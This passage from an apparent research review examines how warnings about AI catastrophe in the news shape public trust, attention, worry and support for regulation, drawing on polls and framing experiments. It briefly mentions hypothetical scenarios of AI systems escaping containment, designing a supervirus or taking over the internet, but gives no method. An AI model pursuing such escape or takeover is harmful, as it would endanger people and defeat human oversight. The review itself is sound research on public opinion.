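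Dramatic warnings can crowd out more moderate accounts of catastrophe. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) complains that media predictions of disaster rely on science fiction, which serves as "a vessel for fear" and does not point to any realistic change in policy. Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright suits over AI, was responding to a New York Times opinion article in which rogue AIs break out of their containers and design a supervirus. He found the breakout plausible and thought it was already happening, but he objected that a reader who pictures malignant machines will not think about the duller ways a badly designed system could cause a catastrophe.

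### What bad news does to readers

In the survey that Sanchis reports alongside CARMA's media analysis, trust in AI rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 30 percent in 2026, even though coverage became gloomier in 2026. If gloomy coverage made people less hopeful, trust should have fallen. The 2026 survey had 6,300 respondents in 19 countries.

The 30 percent is easy to misread because CARMA asked people to choose their strongest feeling about AI and its effects on society: trust, excitement, fear and concern, anger, indifference or none of these. Someone who chose excitement in 2025 and trust in 2026 may trust AI just as much as before, and excitement did decline in most age groups. Among people who chose any of the feelings in 2026, 33 percent chose trust, 29 percent excitement, and 20 percent fear and concern.

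Sanchis suggests that messages presenting AI as a reliable partner may have raised trust. But she also found that signals of trust in the coverage fell from 35 to 26 percent. Her other suggestion, that people increasingly judge AI by using it, fits the figures better. Trust might have risen even more if the coverage had stayed cheerful, and the survey came before the warnings of September 2026. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers simply absorb the mood of the news.

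Brauner and colleagues tested the effect of good and bad news directly, in an experiment with about 1,150 people chosen to match Germany's working population in age and gender. Each read one short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. Half of the articles were positive and half negative, and they dealt with safety, job security or workers' autonomy. In the safety articles, for example, serious injuries either fell by 30 percent or rose by 30 percent. The participants first rated the article and then gave their views on such robots in general:

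| View of workplace robots (percent of scale) | After negative article | After positive article | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 0.31 |
| Benefits | 62.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Overall value | 56.8 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

(Brauner and colleagues label the first row "perceived risks", but they also say that risks seemed higher after the negative article, so the numbers must measure safety.)

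All three differences are statistically significant but modest. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows that the effect on perceived benefits was about a tenth of the usual spread between people. The framing had a far stronger effect on how gloomy readers found the articles than on their views of robots. On a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the effects were 0.383 and 0.050 respectively.

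Every group read an article, so the two-point gap could mean that bad news lowered people's view of the benefits, that good news raised it, or both. The articles also described a workplace technology, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines about extinction before rating AI's benefits.

A second result seems to be stronger evidence of crowding out. Brauner and colleagues report that after a negative article, people who saw high risks gave less weight to benefits when judging the robots' overall value. Perceived risk had no such effect after a positive article. If this is right, bad news can make benefits count for less even among people who still believe in them.

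However, the published table casts doubt on the direction of this effect. A regression coefficient and its test statistic should have the same sign. For risk, the coefficient is −0.687 and the statistic is +7.683, which suggests that the researchers analyzed safety scores and then reversed the sign to describe risk. For the combination of risk and benefits, both numbers are negative, so they may have forgotten to reverse the sign there. In that case, the benefits counted for more, not less, among readers who saw high risks.

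### Did hope fall as worry rose?

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both:

| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
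| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Nearly all of the change happened in the roughly eight months between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The open letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came out in that period, which is the best evidence in these surveys that warnings reduce optimism. But ChatGPT had also just been released, and the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of the warnings. Opinion then barely changed for three years, while warnings continued and coverage grew more critical. The share of people with mixed feelings fell the most, by 10 points, though these people did not necessarily hold moderate views, since a person can be both very excited and very concerned.

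The share of Americans who expected AI to have a positive effect barely changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 17 percent told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web. In February 2026, 16 percent expected a positive effect on society, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew Research Center found that the share who expected AI to mean fewer jobs did grow, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

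Young people have lost more hope than the population as a whole. TechRadar, citing Pew data, reports that the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026. Gallup figures cited by Sanchis show that the share of Generation Z who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27 to 18 percent in one year, and the share who felt excited fell from 36 to 22 percent.

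Yet young people know the benefits well. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older ones, and 56 percent of Gallup's respondents said AI helped them work faster. Their worries also concern their own lives. 80 percent thought that relying on AI would make learning harder, and job losses were the top concern of the under-20s in CARMA's survey. CARMA's list of risks did not include extinction, so the survey did not measure how much that idea troubled them.

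Outside the United States, hope and worry rose together. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and, in a separate question, whether such products make them nervous. Stanford HAI gives these shares of people who agreed:

| Year | More benefits than drawbacks | Makes me nervous |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | 39% |
| 2023 | 54% | 52% |
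| 2024 | 55% | 50% |
| 2025 | 59% | 52% |

Nervousness jumped by 13 points between the first two surveys and then leveled off, much as concern did in Pew's data, but belief in the benefits grew throughout. The set of countries surveyed changed over time, which could account for some of the growth. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* avoids this problem for part of the period by comparing the 26 countries that Ipsos covered in both 2022 and 2024, and it found that belief in the benefits rose in 18 of them.

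### How people hold both

The two surveys' results differ partly because their questions differ. Pew's respondents must choose one answer, so the share who are mainly excited tends to shrink when more people become mainly concerned. Ipsos lets people say they are both nervous and excited. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and excitement rose by 2. The countries surveyed also differ, and Americans and Europeans are generally less excited and more nervous than people in China or Indonesia.

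Hope and alarm often concern different uses of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found the highest expectations in health care, while worries centered on jobs, privacy and loss of control. In one eight-country survey cited in the review, 56 percent of people thought AI in health care was beneficial and 53 percent thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Because these shares add up to more than 100 percent, some people must have held both views.

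People also distinguish between AI's effects on their own lives and its effects on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 23 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for them personally, compared with 16 percent who expected it to be good for society. Almost half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 30 percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 percent said they hurt it. But 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, a view people can hold even if they find it useful every day.

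Hope and alarm about AI sometimes both come from believing that it is powerful. A system that can design a new medicine may also be able to design a poison, so a warning that makes AI seem more capable could raise hope as well as fear, particularly in someone who thinks the outcome depends on how well people manage it.

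## Does urgent coverage win attention, and does it last?

Warnings about AI led the American evening news in September 2026, but hardly anyone began to name AI as the country's top problem. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* poll, the share of Americans who named computers or technology stayed at 1 percent from August through October. Many more people say they are worried when pollsters ask about AI directly. Researchers have studied this gap between worry and attention for decades, mostly on other subjects, such as wars, recessions and climate change.

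### Why attention is limited

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), Jian-Hua Zhu described the public agenda as a zero-sum contest, in which one issue gains attention only when others lose it. Agenda-setting researchers had usually studied one issue at a time, and Zhu objected that people can attend to only a few issues at once.

Suppose 100 voters each name one most important problem: 40 name prices, 30 name a war and 30 name something else. For 10 of them to name AI, those 10 must change their answers. How many switch depends on coverage of prices and the war as well as coverage of AI. Zhu tested the theory on the federal deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, which competed for Americans' attention in the early 1990s, and the results largely supported it. However, part of the competition comes from the poll question, which allows only one answer.

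The economist Anthony Downs had earlier tried to explain how long attention lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public interest in many domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts or interest groups know about a problem, but most of the public does not.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
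3. People realize that a solution would cost a lot of money or require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and some other problem reaches its second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals, though usually more than it did before the cycle began. Agencies and programs that date from the second stage carry on.

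Interest can fade in this way even if the problem has not improved. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people, and do not stay exciting for long. Existential risk from AI loosely fits the first two conditions, since it has harmed nobody so far and comes from a technology that many people find useful. The third is doubtful, because Downs had in mind problems that stay much the same while the public gets used to them. But AI systems change within months, and an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can alarm people again.

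The coverage in September 2026 resembled a very fast version of the second and third stages, because within eight days reporters moved from covering the danger to covering the obstacles to a slowdown. But Downs's theory is about the public's interest, and reporters can tire of a subject before or after their readers do.

A third theory, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one hazard makes them less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006. Americans' concern about climate change fell in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, which seemed to support the hypothesis. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal's *Declining public concern about climate change* (2012) attributed much of the fall to economic insecurity.

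The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than the virus. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, measured worry and attention separately. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. People who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about climate change.

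If AI coverage works the same way, a week of extinction headlines could dominate public discussion without making people less worried about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments fit this, since they found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. The comparison is loose, though, because people lived through the pandemic, whereas they read about extinction from AI. People may also think of extinction and deepfakes as a single subject, "AI", while a virus and a warming climate are clearly separate ones.

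### What people searched for

Search data can show whether a warning made people curious, because looking something up takes a little effort. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used search trends to argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to mobilize the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI.

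Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons for the difference. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a lonely child confiding in a chatbot than a takeover by superintelligent machines, which sounds like a film. Vivid cases also come to mind easily, which makes them seem common. These reasons are plausible, but search data cannot show which of them, if any, is correct.

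The low figure for "AI extinction" is weaker evidence than it appears. Few people who had just heard the 2023 statement would type that exact phrase. They might search for "will AI kill us" or the name of a scientist who signed. Many would have had no reason to search, because they had already read the whole statement in the news. Google's public search tool, the usual source for such comparisons, also reports searches only relative to the busiest point on the chart, so a phrase that thousands of people look up can look like zero beside a more popular one.

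The rise in searches for "AI regulation" is more informative because it compares the same phrase over time. Something evidently changed in late August 2025. The suicides are a reasonable explanation, since a worried parent might want to know what rules apply to chatbots. Students searching the phrase for essays as American schools reopened are a less likely cause, because they would have produced a similar rise in August 2024. A new bill or court case could also have caused the rise.

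Search data also don't measure what searchers think. A search for "AI regulation" could come from a lobbyist looking for ways to weaken a law or a mother who wants a stricter one. People can also be very worried about AI and never look it up, particularly if they get their news from television. Trippenbach and colleagues separately tested which messages persuade people to act, and extinction did worst of six themes.

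### Worried when asked

Trippenbach and colleagues report that by 2025 around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share was holding steady. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland that June. But respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

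Politicians have more reason to act on an issue that voters rank near the top. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue ranks low, officials and lobbyists have more influence over policy than the public does, even if most people favor strict rules.

Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), found that 6 percent of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the 2026 midterm elections, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living.

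Voters also rarely named AI as a top issue in surveys before September. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts to choose the top priority for Congress, and 1 percent chose AI. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters chose AI as the country's biggest issue and another 3 percent as the second biggest. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters, without giving them a list, which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates talk about. In their report, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 29 percent named an economic issue, and fewer than 4 percent named AI, too few for it to appear in the published table.

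### After the September warnings

Polls taken soon after the warnings found a great deal of worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted from September 24 to 27, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from September 18 to 21, found that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. President Trump had called the danger a hoax a few days earlier, but Republicans may already have been less worried.

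Some of this worry predated the warnings. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans held this view in a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the survey organization NORC. Pew had found 63 percent in February. The pollsters may have worded their questions differently, so a small change is possible, but a large jump is unlikely.

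AI's place among voters' priorities depends heavily on what the pollster asks them to do. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives results from another AP-NORC poll, this one from October 8 to 12, that let people choose as many issues as they liked:

| Poll in 2026 | What respondents did | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | Chose one top priority for Congress | 1% |
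| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the country's biggest issue | 1% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | Below 4% |
| Gallup, August to October | Named the most important problem | 1% each month, for all computers and technology |
| AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |

Most of the difference in the last row probably comes from the question rather than from a surge after the warnings. The figure for the war with Iran rose similarly, from 2 percent in Navigator's May poll to 64 percent in AP-NORC's October poll. When people could choose several issues, AI still ranked far below the economy (85 percent), the cost of living (84 percent) and health care (69 percent).

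AP-NORC's two polls also show how much support an issue can lose when it has to compete with others. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. But *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that only about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, about as many as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration and half as many as wanted it to lower the cost of living. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations, but voters can sincerely want such rules and still base their vote on the cost of living.

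Of these series, only Gallup's has comparable figures from before and after the warnings. Its technology category was at 1 percent in April, fell below 0.5 percent from May to July, then returned to 1 percent in August, before Coxon resigned, and stayed there. The September poll began on the first of the month, a week before his post, so October is the better test of the warnings' effect.

The measure is imprecise. Gallup interviews roughly 1,000 adults a month, so 1 percent is about ten people, and rounding could hide a rise from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. AI also has no category of its own, so someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job may answer "unemployment", and someone who blames a data center for their electricity bill may answer "prices". But these polls would have shown it if the warnings had put AI on a par with immigration or health care. AI's rank had not visibly risen by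 October, when the figures end, so there was no rise that could have faded.

This low ranking limits how much AI could have crowded out other issues on the public agenda. If 1 percent of Americans name technology as the top problem, AI can have taken at most 1 percentage point from other issues. Zhu's theory suggests that the displacement mostly ran the other way, with prices and the war crowding out AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in Gallup's October survey. News organizations can make a story prominent for a week, as they did with AI, but people see food prices regularly whether or not the news covers them.

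Opposition to data centers may have come closer to winning votes than any other part of the AI debate. EconoTimes reports that in Gallup's October survey, 30 percent of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72 percent opposed building an AI data center in their own community. Lennard had suspected that the September warnings would distract people from this opposition. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can rule out a small decline, but the issue clearly did not disappear.

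### Does repeated alarm wear people out?

People could also stop listening if the warnings keep coming. One worrying sign is that more of them avoid the news. *Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reports that 42 percent of people surveyed across 48 countries for the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. *DNR* (2026), an advice article for journalists, adds that interest in news has dropped significantly since 2021. The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) describes audiences as a mix of anxious, disengaged and cynical.

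The survey covered fewer countries in 2017, so the actual rise may be somewhat larger or smaller. It also measured avoidance of news in general, and politics, war and crime fill far more of the news than AI does. Someone who turns off the television to avoid war coverage will also miss stories about AI, so avoidance reduces the audience for hopeful ones, such as a report on a new cancer test, as well as for alarming ones.

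Surveys show little sign that people are tired of warnings about AI. If repeated warnings wore people out, concern should have declined after the first wave in 2023, but in Pew's surveys it hardly rose or fell over three more years of warnings. Fatigue might show up first in behavior, for instance if readers skipped the warnings but still told pollsters they were concerned.

Researchers have tested stronger language in experiments on climate news. In 2019 The Guardian told its staff to prefer terms such as "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" to "climate change", which it considered too gentle. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart showed Americans social media posts about climate news that differed in wording, including the new terms. The choice of term had little effect on how engaged people were with the issue. "Climate emergency" made the news seem slightly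 less credible and newsworthy than "climate change" did. The label mattered less than whether the posts described the effects of climate change or action against it.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, a study of more than 5,000 Americans. Participants were less familiar with "climate emergency" than with "climate change" or "global warming", and the term did not make them feel more urgency.

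These experiments may not show that calling AI an emergency would gain few readers and lose some trust, because they changed a label on a subject that Americans had heard about for decades. By contrast, many people who read Hubinger's estimate learned something new, including that a senior employee of an AI company took extinction seriously. Opinions about AI may also be easier to change. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas they asked about, compared with 24 percent on the environment and climate.

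The experiments also measured reactions to a single exposure, so they cannot show how people react to repeated warnings. Warnings about AI often come with dates. By September 2027, readers will be able to check Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. If nothing like that has happened, some may discount the next warning, even though he said only that it could happen.

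## Does urgent framing change support for policy?

Frightening articles about AI make people think much worse of the technology, but they raise support for regulating it only slightly. Very few researchers have tested urgency on its own. In the most direct test, people who read that AI would soon replace workers were no more supportive of retraining programs or limits on automation than people who read that it would take decades. Large majorities favored slower development in polls from September 2026, but they also did in polls taken before that month's warnings.

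### How frightening messages are supposed to work

A fear appeal, such as a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, stresses a threat to persuade people. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, gives the best-known account of when such messages succeed. In her model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. They stop paying attention if it seems trivial or remote. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed action would work and whether anyone can carry it out.

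People who think the remedy would work try to control the danger, while people who doubt it try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message. For example, a woman might read that AI could kill everyone and that a bill in Congress would require companies to submit to outside tests. If she thinks the tests would help and the bill could pass, she may call her senator. If she thinks Congress never passes anything, she may turn the page or decide that the researcher in the story isn't credible.

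A sense of efficacy is harder to create for AI than for smoking, because a smoker can quit alone but no one person can slow AI development. A voter has to believe that a law would work, that politicians would pass it, and perhaps that China would do something similar. The September warnings differed a lot in this respect. Hubinger put the chance of disaster above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, while Amodei attached a list of proposals to his essay. Witte's model implies that Amodei's essay was the better call to action, and that a headline with only Hubinger's number would have led some readers to look for reasons to disbelieve it.

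Adding a remedy seems to help. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 articles for *Appealing to fear* (2015) and found that fear appeals generally worked, and worked better when they included a statement about efficacy. They found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, although Witte's model predicts that this happens when efficacy is low.

The kind of fear may matter too. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment and how much they supported nine climate policies, such as higher taxes on airlines and meat. Total support was scored out of 900, with up to 100 points for each policy. Among people of the same gender with similar scores on the other emotions, those who scored 10 points higher on fear showed about 11 points more support, while those who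 scored 10 points higher on dread showed about 14 points less. None of the other eight emotions, including hope and worry, was clearly linked to support.

A press release about the study, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), describes dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability. Someone who thinks a disaster is inevitable will not expect a policy to prevent it, so the result seems to fit Witte's model. But participants rated only the word "dread", and they may not have understood it that way.

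The study also can't show that dread turned anyone against a policy. Participants rated their emotions after answering the climate policy questions, so their opinions may have affected their mood. Fear and dread often occur together, and a person 10 points higher on both would support the policies by only about 3 points less out of 900. Gradidge and colleagues tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and 30 tests would produce one or two significant results by chance. Neither fear nor dread predicted whether people would work through a tedious number-spotting task to have trees planted.

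### What frightening and hopeful articles do

An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford comes closest to testing these ideas on AI. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. One covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

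The frightening article did the most to raise both perceptions of risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9 percent rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. People who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to want a pause, perhaps because someone who thinks researchers are solving a problem has less reason to stop them.

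The results for regulation were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The hopeful article had the largest effect, though the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. Its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work and found the article more credible. People who felt more afraid also supported the agency more, so the hopeful article probably did well because it made a remedy seem realistic, not because it kept people calm.

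American surveys about climate change show a similar link between fear and support for restrictions. In *Emotional signatures of climate policy support*, Myers, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz found that fear correlated most closely with support for regulation, such as stricter emissions standards, and hope with support for investment in clean energy. These correlations do not show that a hopeful article would make readers prefer investment.

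The dissertation's results are tentative. Its author has said she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also wrote only one article for each emotional tone, so something other than emotion may explain the differences. Because all three articles described rapid progress, comparing the frightening one with the hopeful one doesn't test the effect of urgency.

A message's length may matter as much as its tone. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested single sentences, including a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 percent among people who read the warning, 59 percent among those who read a hopeful sentence and 58 percent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference on their own.

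Full articles had larger effects in a survey experiment from May 2024. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of just over 400 words. The positive and negative articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs and schools. The negative one warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. On a scale from 1 to 7, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

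There are two reasons for some caution about these results. The published text gives the same pair of numbers, 0.24 and 0.67, for the question of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so this may have left the other two groups with more patient participants.

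Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They gave 2,142 Americans a text about how AI saves energy, a text about how much energy it consumes, or no text. To compare the two experiments, the table below divides each effect by the full length of the scale:

| Text | View of AI's effects | Support for regulation |
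|---|---|---|
| 2024 experiment: AI's risks | −13.3% | +3.5% |
| 2024 experiment: AI's benefits | +6.7% | No clear change |
| Brodeur and colleagues: energy costs | −14.7% | +2.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues: energy savings | +10.3% | −2.1% (could be chance) |

In both experiments, bad news changed people's view of AI roughly four or five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. One likely reason is that regulation was already popular. In Brodeur and colleagues' control group, average support was 42 on a scale from −100 to 100, which left many people little room to move up. Another likely reason is that thinking less of AI does not make people think better of regulators.

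The energy result for regulation is also fragile. Brodeur and colleagues got a P value of 0.027 using a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the direction they predicted. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the standard threshold of 0.05.

The good news about energy had a much larger effect on support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling, raising it by 15 points on the 200-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text dealt with energy efficiency in buildings, which the subsidy was meant to improve. This suggests that describing what a policy would achieve can win it more support. Attributing the text to a scientist or to a journalist made almost no difference.

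The bad news also affected readers' views on subjects that the text did not mention. People who read about AI's electricity use became about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Readers may therefore not treat AI dangers separately, which would make a story about one danger less likely to crowd out concern about another.

### Does an earlier date change anything?

To test the effect of nearness alone, a researcher has to describe the same danger to everyone and change only how soon it will arrive. Hardly anyone has done this for AI. The best example is an experiment on job losses by Menon of UC Merced and Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Participants read a forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read none. The earliest date was less than three years away at the time.

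In general, forecasts with earlier dates did not make people more worried about job losses. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading any forecast made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their views on policy.

In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a close deadline can make a warning less credible, as the term "climate emergency" did in the experiments on climate news. But a significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 do not prove that the two forecasts had different effects.

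Many participants may also have expected AI to arrive soon. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which draws on surveys from 2021 to 2023, reports a median forecast of two years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Someone who already believed that would have learned little from a forecast of 2026.

A closer date can also make a remedy look useless. A nurse who reads that AI could replace her in 2060 has decades to retrain. If she reads that it will happen in two years, and retraining takes three, she may reasonably conclude that a retraining program would come too late. In terms of the urgency formula from climate science, she needs more time than she has left. The earlier date makes the danger feel closer and the remedy seem less effective, and the two effects could cancel out.

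The study could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of around 0.16 standard deviations but not one much smaller. The study also dealt with jobs and policies for helping workers. People might respond differently to an early date for human extinction, or to a proposal for a pause, which takes effect sooner than a retraining program.

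In *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, Choi had people read news stories that covered both AI's advantages and its drawbacks. Readers saw greater risks, but not greater benefits, when the stories placed AI's effects in the near future instead of the distant future. A balanced story about AI's effects next year may therefore worry readers more than the same story about 2050. However, seeing greater risks does not necessarily lead people to support a law, as Menon and Zhang's participants showed.

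Climate research gives little reason to expect urgent framing to have a large effect. Gradidge and colleagues drew their participants from a project that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people around the world. Making climate change feel closer was one of the few that had any effect, but the effect was small and did not extend to behavior. "Closer" in such research can mean nearer in place as well as in time.

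A better test for AI would give all participants the same warning about loss of control, changing only the date (2028, 2035 or 2060, for example), and then ask whether they support a pause and outside testing of AI models. Some participants should also read that the work has to start now whatever the date, because saying a danger is near is different from saying people need to act now.

### Which warnings do people find compelling?

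Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to find out which would lead people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

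Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think these messages do badly because the risk is abstract and far off, with no immediate personal stakes. If they are right, warnings with near dates should do better, but they did not test this.

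The method makes people choose between messages, which prevents them from calling every one compelling. But there was no control group. Existential risk could come last because all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition and those about extinction did so slightly less than the others. It could also come last because its messages discouraged people from signing. Either case could produce these scores, so they do not show that warnings of extinction fail to increase support for policy.

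Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could lower the theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt reality scored very badly, and without it the mental health theme would have scored about average. Three better-written messages on extinction might also have changed that theme's ranking.

Trippenbach and colleagues also had a campaign in mind. They hope that anger over jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, so they had reason to welcome results that supported this strategy. But they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings come last.

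The research firm Engagious ran focus groups on AI in July and August 2026, weeks before Coxon resigned. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. The account horrified many participants and had what Engagious calls a "sizable persuasive effect".

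This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond to concrete events, but it suggests that catastrophe can become concrete too. The finding also gives reason to doubt that the September warnings would be effective, since they relied heavily on the same executives. In July, however, those executives had not yet jointly called for a slowdown, and conservatives might have taken them more seriously once they asked for limits on their own business.

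The two rounds are not a controlled comparison, because Engagious also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious was looking for a story that would win support for safety rules. Its summary describes reactions but doesn't give scores.

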